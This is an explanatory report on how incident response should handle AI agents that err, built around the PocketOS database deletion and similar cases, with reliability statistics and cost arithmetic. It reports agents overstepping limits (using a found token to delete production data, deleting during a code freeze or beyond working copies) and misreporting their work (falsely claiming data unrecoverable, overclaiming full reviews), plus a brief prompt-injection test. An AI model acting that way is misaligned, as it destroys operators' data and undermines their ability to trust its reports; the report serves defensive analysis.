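# Incident response for AI agents that make mistakes: why methods built for intruders fall short

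## What incident response assumes about an intruder

Incident response is the work an organisation does to detect, stop and repair harm to its computer systems, and to make a repeat less likely. Its methods were developed mostly for break-ins. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an intruder, in its glossary entry for *intrusion*, as someone who gets into a system, or tries to, "without having authorization to do so". Intrusion response is incident response designed for that unauthorised outsider. The team cancels the stolen password, locks the outsider out and fixes the weakness that let them in.

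Organisations now also deliberately give AI systems access. A delegated agent is an AI system that someone has given tools and access to act on their behalf, and its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and grants the access. For example, an airline's refund agent reads a passenger's message, looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and, if they allow it, sends the money back. The agent needs working credentials for the booking and payment systems to do this, and the airline supplied them because it wants the agent to handle refunds.

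Such an agent can go wrong with nobody attacking it. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers describe a hypothetical airline agent that gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Whatever the fare rules require, at least two of those answers are wrong. The team also tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The same agent often produced different outcomes on the same task, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could also change what the agent did. The models dated from early 2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may well err less often. Over that period, though, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally.

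### Agent error and compromise

An agent error is a harmful action by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. For example, the refund agent might misread the fare rules and pay out on a non-refundable ticket. A compromise is an attacker's control of an account, a system or an agent, including control through planted instructions. The refund agent is compromised if it follows hidden text in a passenger's message and sends refunds to a stranger's card, even if the attacker never used a password.

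NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether planted instructions could make an agent email everyone the user had a meeting with and include a link that an attacker could control. The agent frequently complied, both on this task and on tasks in two other areas of risk.

In the first minutes, an agent's error and a compromise can look identical because both use the agent's own valid credentials. The sensible first step in either case is to stop the agent. After that, responders to a compromise have an intruder to find and block, and a channel through which the instructions came. Neither exists when the agent has made an error while doing its own job.

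US officials have begun to draw a similar line. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for advice on agent security and listed attacks on agents separately from harm that agents cause "in the absence of adversarial inputs". *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), distinguishes "AI under attack" from "AI-induced incidents". The second category is broader than agent error because it also includes people's misuse of a model for crime. The term "uninstructed" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is closer to agent error because it excludes actions directed by the operator or any adversary.

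An AI system can also be an intruder's tool. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports a November 2026 alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about AI tools that attackers use to run break-ins. According to the agency, these tools let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. Nobody at the victim organisation gave the tools access, so intrusion response applies in full, but must be faster. The choice of response depends much more on who granted the access and who directed the act than on whether the actor is software.

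### The response cycle, old and new

*Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) sets out NIST's older four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The cycle would apply, for example, to an attacker who has tricked an employee into giving up a password and is now copying customer files.

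Preparation happened months earlier, when the team collected contact lists, network diagrams, forensic software and backups, and set its systems to keep logs. Detection starts when a person or a tool spots something odd in those logs. The responders establish whether an incident has occurred, open a timestamped record, and rank the case against others by its effect on services, its effect on information and the effort needed to recover. Containment means stopping ongoing harm, here perhaps by disconnecting a server. During eradication, the team deletes malware, disables breached accounts and fixes the vulnerabilities the attacker exploited. During recovery, it restores clean backups, rebuilds machines and changes passwords so that the organisation can return to normal work. Within several days, everyone involved meets to discuss what happened, how well the staff coped and what would prevent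 a similar incident.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide as its third revision in April 2025. A growing workload prompted the change. When the older cycle appeared, incidents were fairly rare and usually took a day or two to resolve, so a separate group of specialists could work through the cycle and then rest. Now incidents are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

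So NIST replaced the closed cycle with the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover what used to be preparation: setting policy, knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and putting safeguards in place. Detect covers detection and analysis, while Respond and Recover cover containment, eradication and recovery. Lessons from all six functions can feed into an "Improvement" category inside Identify at any time, whereas teams following the older guide mostly saved them for a meeting at the end.

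The diagram changed more than the remedies did. Eradication in 2025 still means deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and dealing with exploited vulnerabilities.

Some of this guidance could cover an agent's mistake. The third revision takes its definition of an incident from US law. The definition covers events that endanger systems or information "without lawful authority", and also violations of law or of security and acceptable-use policies. An agent that broke a written policy might well fall under the second part. NIST's glossary has another definition that leaves out lawful authority altogether, and Cichonski and colleagues had a category, "improper usage", for authorised users who break the rules. But all seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues give have an attacker as the subject, and the remedies fit the examples better than they fit the definition. RockCyber,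 a security consultancy, tells readers of its *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) that their incident response plan "assumes a human adversary".

### Revocation, bans and hardening

Three measures do most of the work of keeping an outsider out, and each has a good reason behind it.

Revocation means cancelling the credentials that give an account or agent access, such as passwords or the keys that programs use instead. It works against an outsider because the stolen credential is their only means of access, unless they have already planted another way in. The employee who owned the password gets a new one and keeps working. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker who reportedly got into several devices in February 2026 with credentials stolen in past incidents. Those credentials would not have worked if their owners had cancelled them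 after the earlier thefts.

A ban excludes an account, an agent or a product from a service for good. A shop that bans a fraudster loses no business it wanted. But outsiders return under new names, so a ban seldom stops them permanently, though it makes each return harder. Microsoft disrupted 750 million fake accounts belonging to a single group, Storm-1152. Lists that block known bad inputs to AI systems have a similar weakness. Microsoft's security team considers them necessary in the first hours of an incident but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because adversaries adapt.

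Hardening means changing a system after an incident to close the route that led to harm. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) quotes a narrow NIST definition, which describes a process to "eliminate a means of attack by patching vulnerabilities and turning off nonessential services". Hardening works well against intruders for two reasons. First, ordinary software behaves the same way each time, so responders can replay the attack, find and repair the faulty code, and check that the attack now fails for this attacker and anyone else who tries it. Second, legitimate users almost never needed the flaw, so closing it takes nothing away from them.

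### The assumptions, and where an agent departs from them

Incident response methods rest on a few assumptions about the actor, which security teams rarely need to state because they are obviously true of an intruder.

| Assumption | Why it holds for an outsider | What is true of a delegated agent |
|---|---|---|
| The actor has no rightful business there | Being inside is already the offence | The operator granted the access for a job; only some actions are wrong |
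| Excluding it costs nothing | The victim wanted no work from it | Its work stops, or someone else must do it |
| Removing it removes the cause | The harm came from the attacker's intent | The tendency to err lies in the model and its set-up, and returns with the next copy |
| The route used is the thing to fix | A patch closes the flaw to everyone | The route is often a permission the job needs, and the next error may take another |
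| Sanctions or effort deter a return | Attacks cost money and risk prosecution | The agent bears no such cost; its operator or developer has to change it |

NIST's guidance does cover the harm a response can cause. Cichonski and colleagues list service availability among the criteria for choosing a containment strategy, and Nelson and colleagues tell teams to weigh the disruption that recovery may cause. But this harm falls on bystanders, such as customers and staff who need a server the team has taken offline. Teams following either guide have no reason to count the intruder's lost work, whereas the refund agent's work is the main thing lost when a team shuts it down.

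Replacing the agent may not remove the cause. If the airline cancels the agent's key and starts a fresh copy of the same model with a new one, the copy will have the same tendency to err. Switching supplier might help in a particular case, but in the Princeton measurements the models of all three companies scored similarly on reliability, and a more accurate model was not always more consistent. A different agent would also have its own error rate, the expected number of harmful errors per task or per day, which the airline would not yet know.

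Hardening keeps more of its value than the table may suggest, but how much depends on the pattern of the errors. Princeton University's researchers compare two equally accurate models, one that fails on a fixed set of tasks its operator can identify and one that fails on different tasks each time. A targeted fix works well for the first kind. If the refund agent always misreads one fare class, for example, the airline can send that class to a human. When failures are scattered, the same fix prevents only one of many possible errors. It is also harder to tell whether a fix has worked. Microsoft's team points out that a prompt which produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow, so one clean test proves little, and it recommends a period of sustained monitoring after each repair. Some permissions can't be removed because the agent needs them to do its job. Blocking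 the refund agent from sending money would prevent wrong payments, but it would also prevent refunds.

Deterrence is the part of incident response that applies least well to agents. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations share detection methods, partly because attackers have to build or buy their tools and wider detection cuts the return on that investment. Cichonski and colleagues tell teams to consider keeping evidence for a prosecution. An agent has made no such investment and cannot be prosecuted. Telling it to take more care takes little effort and may do some good, but most of the agents in the Princeton tests could not tell which tasks they would get right and which they would fail, which limits what a warning can achieve. The people who build and run the agent can still respond to penalties.

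### Attackers come back too

A security engineer could fairly object that the field has never assumed a breach happens only once. Cichonski and colleagues warned in 2012 that a successfully attacked resource "is often attacked again". Nelson and colleagues tell organisations that another incident is "inevitable" and put continuous improvement in the middle of their model. They also list four legitimate responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, share its consequences with another party, or accept it as it stands. On this view, an agent that errs at some rate is another recurring risk that the framework already covers.

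Much of the incident response cycle carries over to agents unchanged. Logs and tested backups are as useful after a wrong deletion as after ransomware. Microsoft's team also keeps the rules that responders stop the harm before they investigate it and that one person is clearly in command. The old ranking by recoverability is still useful because it makes responders ask early whether they can reverse the harm.

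Defenders expect attackers to keep trying, but they want no attack to succeed, and they would lose nothing if none did. For them, continuous improvement means getting better at keeping attackers out. The operator of an agent, however, wants to put it back to work after it makes a mistake. Suppose an airline's agent handles a thousand refund requests a day and gets five wrong. The only sure way to prevent those five errors is to stop the agent from handling any requests. The airline would then have to pay people to do the work, and they would make some mistakes too.

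Running an agent therefore normally means accepting or reducing the risk, and to do either sensibly the airline needs facts that a team chasing an intruder can mostly do without. It has to know how often the agent errs, what a typical error costs, and whether anyone can reverse the agent's completed actions, and at what cost. The airline can easily pay a refund a day after the agent wrongly refused it, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong person.

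## The PocketOS deletion: revoking access after the damage is done

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent took about nine seconds to delete PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, both published accounts. The accounts conflict in places, but together they establish most of what happened.

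In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held production data.

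This was an agent error, since neither Crane nor an attacker told the agent to delete anything. But unlike the refund agent, Cursor was using a token that Crane had never meant it to use. The agent got access much as an intruder might, by finding a credential. This makes the case a fairly easy test for intrusion response, because PocketOS would have lost very little by cancelling a token that it didn't want the agent to have.

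### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He didn't know that it could also delete volumes, and he complains that Railway's tokens have no scopes, so that each one is "effectively root". In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. Crane's token had the broadest scope, the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

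A narrower token might not have saved the database, though. A token limited to staging would have, but one for managing production domains has to reach production. The ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a holder can act but not what they can do there. Only another option, designed for third-party apps, lets a user grant more specific permissions.

Some later retellings get the mechanism wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used an Amazon Web Services key and then searched for the backups, but both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token and a single command. The difference matters for incident response because a separate search for backups would have given responders a chance to intervene.

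### What PocketOS lost and got back

Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but its API, the interface that programs use, erased them at once. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and after the deletion the dashboard showed none available. Crane concluded that the backups were gone and restored a three-month-old copy.

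On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

The data had survived. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not customers have set up their own backups. Abdelwahab writes that the delete command had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered the database in full, though he doesn't specify from which copy. Crane and Railway had both confirmed the recovery by April 30, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib, 2026). But more than 30 hours after the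 deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and that uncertainty caused much of the harm.

### Nine seconds to delete, ten minutes to notice

Crane detected the deletion quickly and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken only nine seconds. A better alarm would hardly have helped, because someone would still have had to read the alert, understand it, find the right token and cancel it in that time. Short-lived tokens wouldn't have helped either. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, and even a token that expired after one minute would have outlasted the deletion.

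Responders have more time to limit harm by revoking access when they face an intruder. Six months later, an attacker broke into Railway by exploiting a flaw in its build servers (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). The break-in began at 07:28 on October 20, and an alert reached an engineer six and a half hours later. The team replaced the stolen credential ten hours after the break-in and evicted the attacker after about 26 hours. They were far slower than Crane, but they limited the harm because the attacker was still trying other routes.

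At PocketOS, revoking the token came too late to save the deleted volume, but it was still worth doing. The token gave access to everything in the account, so the agent, or anyone else who came across the file, could have deleted more. Revocation also protects against a second error by the agent. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair it.

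Removing the agent would achieve less, because closing the Cursor session would stop it but a new session would be just as prone to mistakes. There was also no obvious replacement. Crane points out that he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model and had written explicit safety rules into the project. Cursor's instructions to the model also forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

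The hardening was the most useful step. Railway still let customers delete volumes through the API, since they need to, but made the API hold deleted volumes for 48 hours, as the dashboard did. It also delayed the deletion of backups. If Railway had made this change a week earlier, Crane could have reversed the deletion within minutes of noticing it. The delay also protects customers whose agents delete volumes for quite different reasons, while a patch against one kind of attack seldom protects so broadly.

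### When the agent uses someone else's credential

Cancelling Crane's token would probably have interrupted only some work on web addresses. At many organisations, revoking an agent's access would disrupt more, because the agent shares an account with other software or a person. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that 43% of organisations run agents on shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. The most common way to contain an agent, at 49%, was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens. Aembit, a company that sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are best treated as rough.

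Suppose the airline's refund agent works under a supervisor's login and starts paying the wrong people. If the security team cancels the login, the agent stops, but the supervisor is locked out too, and may be the person who knows how to recall a payment. If a second agent handles baggage claims through the same login, those claims stop as well. A team that foresees these problems may hesitate to cancel the login, and the agent will keep paying the wrong people in the meantime.

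The OpenID Foundation also warns that when an agent signs in as a person, the logs attribute everything it does to that person. Its members have seen insurance companies whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. In the airline's case, the log would show the supervisor sending money to strangers. Investigators might suspect the supervisor of fraud, or assume that someone had stolen the password and search for a nonexistent intruder. Railway's API similarly could not distinguish the agent's delete command from one sent by a deployment script.

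The remedy is to give each agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for, so that the team can switch off one agent without affecting that person's account or any other agent. NIST's *Back to the Future* gives businesses much the same advice. But letting an agent use the person's identity is still more convenient. Railway's set-up page for coding agents, for example, advertises a single command that leaves the agent "signed in as you".

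A separate identity wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent found a different credential. NIST warns that agents with strictly limited access may still use "orphaned credentials" they find, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Limiting what an agent can do therefore also requires removing stray keys from every place it can read.

### The agent's report is evidence to check

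Nine months earlier, another coding agent had also deleted a production database. The agent came from Replit, a service for building software by chatting with an AI, and the database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing.

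The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his summary of the claim, which was that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. He could have learned this sooner from Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as listing "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

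A false report of this kind can do more damage than the original error, because a responder who believes it may stop looking for the data or overwrite the old database with a new one. At PocketOS, the false report came from Railway's dashboard and documentation rather than from the agent. They made the backups seem lost, so Crane went back to a three-month-old copy. In both cases, the first report on whether the data could be recovered was too pessimistic, and someone with access to the underlying systems had to check it.

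Agents also misreport ordinary work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. None of these agents had to explain an accident, so the figures don't measure how accurately agents describe their own mistakes, but they give responders good reason to read the record of an agent's actions before its summary.

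The PocketOS agent's explanation, which Crane calls a confession, needs the same care. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane could compare those rules with his own project files, and Railway could confirm the command, but nobody can check whether the agent made that guess. A model asked afterwards why it did something will produce a plausible reason, which may not be the real one. The way people ask can make this worse, and an apology written on demand is weak evidence of what went wrong. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin berated the Replit agent and had it write a grovelling apology, and argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea.

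An agent that misunderstands the system will probably make the wrong repairs. Vanlightly argues this in *Remediation*, partly from a case in which Google's Gemini agent failed to create a folder, carried on as if it had succeeded, and lost a user's files by moving them to the nonexistent folder. The agent can still provide information for the investigation, but a person or a separate recovery system should direct the repair.

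### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

During the incident, nobody at PocketOS or Railway could say whether the deletion was reversible. An operator can work that out in advance. Vanlightly suggests listing the damage an agent could do with each of its tools and permissions, then asking whether someone could undo each damaging action. The answers fall into three classes.

| Class | Example | What the operator needs beforehand | What responders do |
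|---|---|---|---|
| Undoable | Deleting a database that has a surviving copy | A delay before erasure, or a backup the agent can't reach | Restore it before anything overwrites the data |
| Can only be compensated for | Billing customers who have lost their accounts | Records of who was affected and how | Refund them, apologise, correct the accounts |
| Final | Sending a confidential email that the wrong person reads | A check before the agent acts | Warn those affected and limit what follows |

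An action's class depends partly on the interface used to perform it. On the day of the PocketOS incident, Railway let users undo a volume deletion within two days if they had made it through the dashboard, but offered no undo for the same deletion through the API. An operator who had tested only the dashboard would have put volume deletion in the wrong class. The class can also change with time. Railway eventually restored the data, but the rental companies' Saturday morning had already been disrupted. Part of the harm to them was final by then, and the rest called for compensation.

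Sorting actions this way shows which ones should require human approval. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone. That would probably have saved the database. But the OpenID Foundation warns that people who face hundreds of requests start approving them by reflex. If the operator makes most actions reversible, it can require approval only for the few that aren't, and people are more likely to read those requests properly.

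Several old techniques from database design can make an action reversible. With journaling, the system logs each operation before carrying it out, so responders can see what they have to reverse. Keeping earlier versions of the data lets them restore one. Delayed deletion is simpler still, since the system hides the data at once and erases it only after a set period. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

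Nobody could have stopped the deletion in time, but with a 48-hour delay Crane could easily have done so. A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before it takes effect. If an agent deletes a seldom-used archive at six on a Friday evening, the archive is gone for good by six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The delay also doesn't protect records that an agent overwrites instead of deleting, because there is no deletion to delay.

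Backups cover both of those cases if the agent can't reach them. Crane complained that the same command could delete both a Railway volume and its backups. Storing a copy in another building doesn't solve this if the agent can find a credential that lets it delete that copy. The backup's age matters too. PocketOS had to rebuild three months of bookings because its copy was three months old, whereas a daily backup would have left a day's bookings to rebuild.

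Restoring data is also risky, because a hurried responder can overwrite good data with old. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a command, added in September, that restores a database to a chosen moment as a separate service, leaving the original unchanged. If the responder picks the wrong moment, they can try again. However, Railway offers the command to agents as well as people, and the same set of commands manages volume backups and their schedules. An operator who gives an agent those commands should keep at least one more copy of the data that can only be accessed with a credential that isn't stored on any machine where the agent works.

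## Repeated deletions: estimating how often an agent will err again

Agents have also deleted the wrong data for operators who had neither PocketOS's stray token nor a hosting company whose API lacked an undo.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an incident in July 2026 in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent used a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a scratch database it can empty, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables and rebuilt them from out-of-date instructions, so two tables that the instructions didn't mention disappeared altogether. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources.

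In September, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of another developer's working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to work only on copies. Ten of eleven repair tasks went well, but the last required the agent to rebuild a test folder with 614 pointers to folders elsewhere on the computer. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the real files. It also deleted the file history kept by Git, a version-control system, which a programmer would normally use to recover the files.

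Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that in November Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while renumbering pages. The files were recoverable because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

The evidence for these cases is uneven. The July and September cases each rest on one developer's Reddit post, and the September post is no longer online. Two other cases also come from single users. *CRITICAL BUG* reports that Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a C: drive, and a post in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reports that OpenAI's coding agent caused the loss of 240 GB of data.

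One widely reported case probably wasn't an agent error. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a Swedish newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in the matter, but its named programme director is still a better source than anonymous ones. The backup had failed, so the editors had to recut the whole series from raw footage.

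In the July and September cases, the agent was wrong about what its command would affect. The events leading to the two deletions had little else in common, and a fix for one would not have prevented the other. As at PocketOS, how much the victims lost depended largely on which copies of their data survived.

### A catalogue of 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, include another Antigravity case in a much larger collection. They searched two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged as agentic, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They discarded 255, for example because the product wasn't an agent or nothing had gone wrong, and kept 695.

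Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots. In 453 of the cases a person was involved at every step, and in the other 242 the agent worked largely alone. The researchers sorted the cases into 12 failure modes, and a single case could belong to several. As a check, two of them separately coded the same 139 cases, and their agreement on the modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

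The mode that matters most for recovery is "no effective repair", which covers 42 cases. Sometimes a correction doesn't last, as when Microsoft Copilot's false accusations against a German journalist returned three days after they were removed. The agent can also destroy what a repair would need. The Antigravity user asked the agent to clear one project's cache, but it deleted an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed.

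In other cases, the agent harms a third party. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. A backup kept by the operator would not have helped, because the waiting list was in the gym's system.

### The missing denominator

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported, not how often each failure happens, so dividing 42 by 695 doesn't show that people can't repair 6% of agent failures. Their search also missed cases. In a random sample of 280 records that the search had left out, 23 qualified, which suggests that it missed about 230 cases in all.

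A more complete collection still wouldn't yield an error rate, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. If those agents carried out a million tasks in total, they caused damage about once in 5,000 tasks; if they carried out a billion, about once in five million. The count of cases is also doubtful. Someone collecting cases from headlines would have included the Swedish series and missed any deletion that a company handled quietly.

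The September developer did report the total number of tasks, and one of the eleven went wrong. But the public heard about those tasks only because the last one went wrong. People whose agents completed all eleven without a mistake had no reason to post about it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) instead draws on 20,574 real coding sessions and breaks the failures down by symptom. Agents went beyond the request in 10.2% of the failures and made mistakes operating the computer, such as using incorrect paths, in 2.9%. These figures help an operator decide what to watch for, but they don't give the chance that a task will end in a serious loss.

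Benchmarks count every run, but their error rates don't transfer well between agents. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management runs. The same model behaved very differently depending on the framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. A model's published rate may therefore not apply to an operator who runs it in a different framework.

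### How consistently agents repeat a task

Repeated runs show how far to trust one good result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports newer Princeton tests of 15 models released up to mid-2026, with five runs of each task. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never completes it, 0 if the agent completes it half the time, and only 0.36 if the agent completes it in four runs out of five. Average consistency was still low, even for the newest models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

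More encouragingly, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones in simulated customer service, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which is a concern for the airline with the refund agent.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On roughly two tasks in five, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and may do better.

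By their figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2% of single runs. If every task had been equally risky and every run independent, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 35% of tasks (0.702³). It did so on 61.2%. The failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so running each task several times would show an operator many of the ones that need a targeted fix.

Clearer instructions also raised Claude's score for succeeding in all three attempts to 67.3%, and the GPT-5 agent's from 45.4% to 57.6%. However, the researchers could see the benchmark's marking criteria when they wrote the instructions, and an operator would have to work out equally precise criteria alone. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice was less dependable, making two smaller models more consistent and a third less so.

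None of these tests is large enough to measure how often rare disasters happen. The customer-service test used by Rabanser and colleagues has 26 tasks, so five runs of each make 130 runs. An agent that does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks has about a 1.3% chance of doing it in 130 runs, so nearly every such agent would pass.

### How long until the next one

An operator has to count its own agent's tasks and errors. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer recorded 118 failures by coding agents, six of them destructive or risky. An operator that also has even a rough count of tasks can use simple arithmetic to estimate how often its agent will err again.

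Suppose a company's agent carries out 500 database maintenance tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 ends in a harmful deletion. The company should expect a deletion every 20 days on average. Over 30 days the agent does 15,000 tasks. If the errors are independent, the chance that no task ends in a harmful deletion is 0.9999^15,000, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one deletion is about 78%.

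After a deletion, the company makes a fix that cuts the error rate by 60%. This would be a good result for most fixes, but the chance of another deletion in the next 30 days is still 45%. If one happens, managers may wrongly decide that the fix failed. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because even with no fix the company would have had a 22% chance of a month without deletions, and someone would probably have been given credit for it.

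Showing with 95% confidence, the usual standard, that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a harmful error, or 60 days. At this standard, an agent with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 should have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. Statisticians estimate the number of tasks by dividing three by the rate, a shortcut called the rule of three.

Sixty days is a long trial, and even a good agent will probably fail it. With the 60% fix in place, the agent has a 30% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a deletion. If it makes one deletion, the company needs about 47,000 tasks in total, or 95 days, to reach the same confidence. A new version of the model may well be released in that time, and strictly speaking, the count should then start again.

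### When keeping the agent pays

The company can ask whether the agent is worth keeping without knowing the error rate precisely. On average, the agent is worth keeping if the value of a task is greater than the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error. Value is measured after running costs and relative to the best alternative.

Say each task is worth $4 and each deletion costs $30,000. At one deletion in 10,000 tasks, the expected loss is $3 a task, which leaves a margin of $1. The company could increase the margin by making deletions rarer or cheaper.

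| The company's position | Errors per 10,000 tasks | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Loss per error | Margin per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1 | 78% | $30,000 | $1.00 |
| A fix removes 60% of errors | 0.4 | 45% | $30,000 | $2.80 |
| Better recovery cuts the loss | 1 | 78% | $3,000 | $3.70 |
| Both | 0.4 | 45% | $3,000 | $3.88 |

Cutting the loss from each error to a tenth helps more here than removing most of the errors, and it is often easier. An ordinary Dropbox feature saved Baude's syllabus. A delay before erasure, like the one Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion, can also save deleted data.

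When errors cost less, the company also needs a less precise estimate of how often they happen. If the agent has made one harmful deletion in its first 10,000 tasks, the best estimate of its error rate is one in 10,000, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. At the top of that range, a loss of $30,000 per deletion would cost the company almost $17 a task, and keeping the agent would be a serious mistake. A loss of $3,000 per deletion would cost $1.67 a task, and the company would still gain from keeping it. Good recovery lets the company make a sound decision after one incident, without waiting months for better statistics.

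### Where the averages mislead

The calculation assumes that the company will still exist to collect its $4 a task. If a $30,000 loss would bankrupt it, the relevant figure is the 78%, not the positive average. Much lower rates can be unacceptable too. An agent that does 500 tasks a day and makes a ruinous error once in a million tasks has about a 17% chance of making one within a year.

Testing can't show that an agent is reliable enough when a single error could be ruinous. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. An operator facing a ruinous loss will never gather enough error-free tasks to trust the agent on its record, so the operator has to limit what the agent can do.

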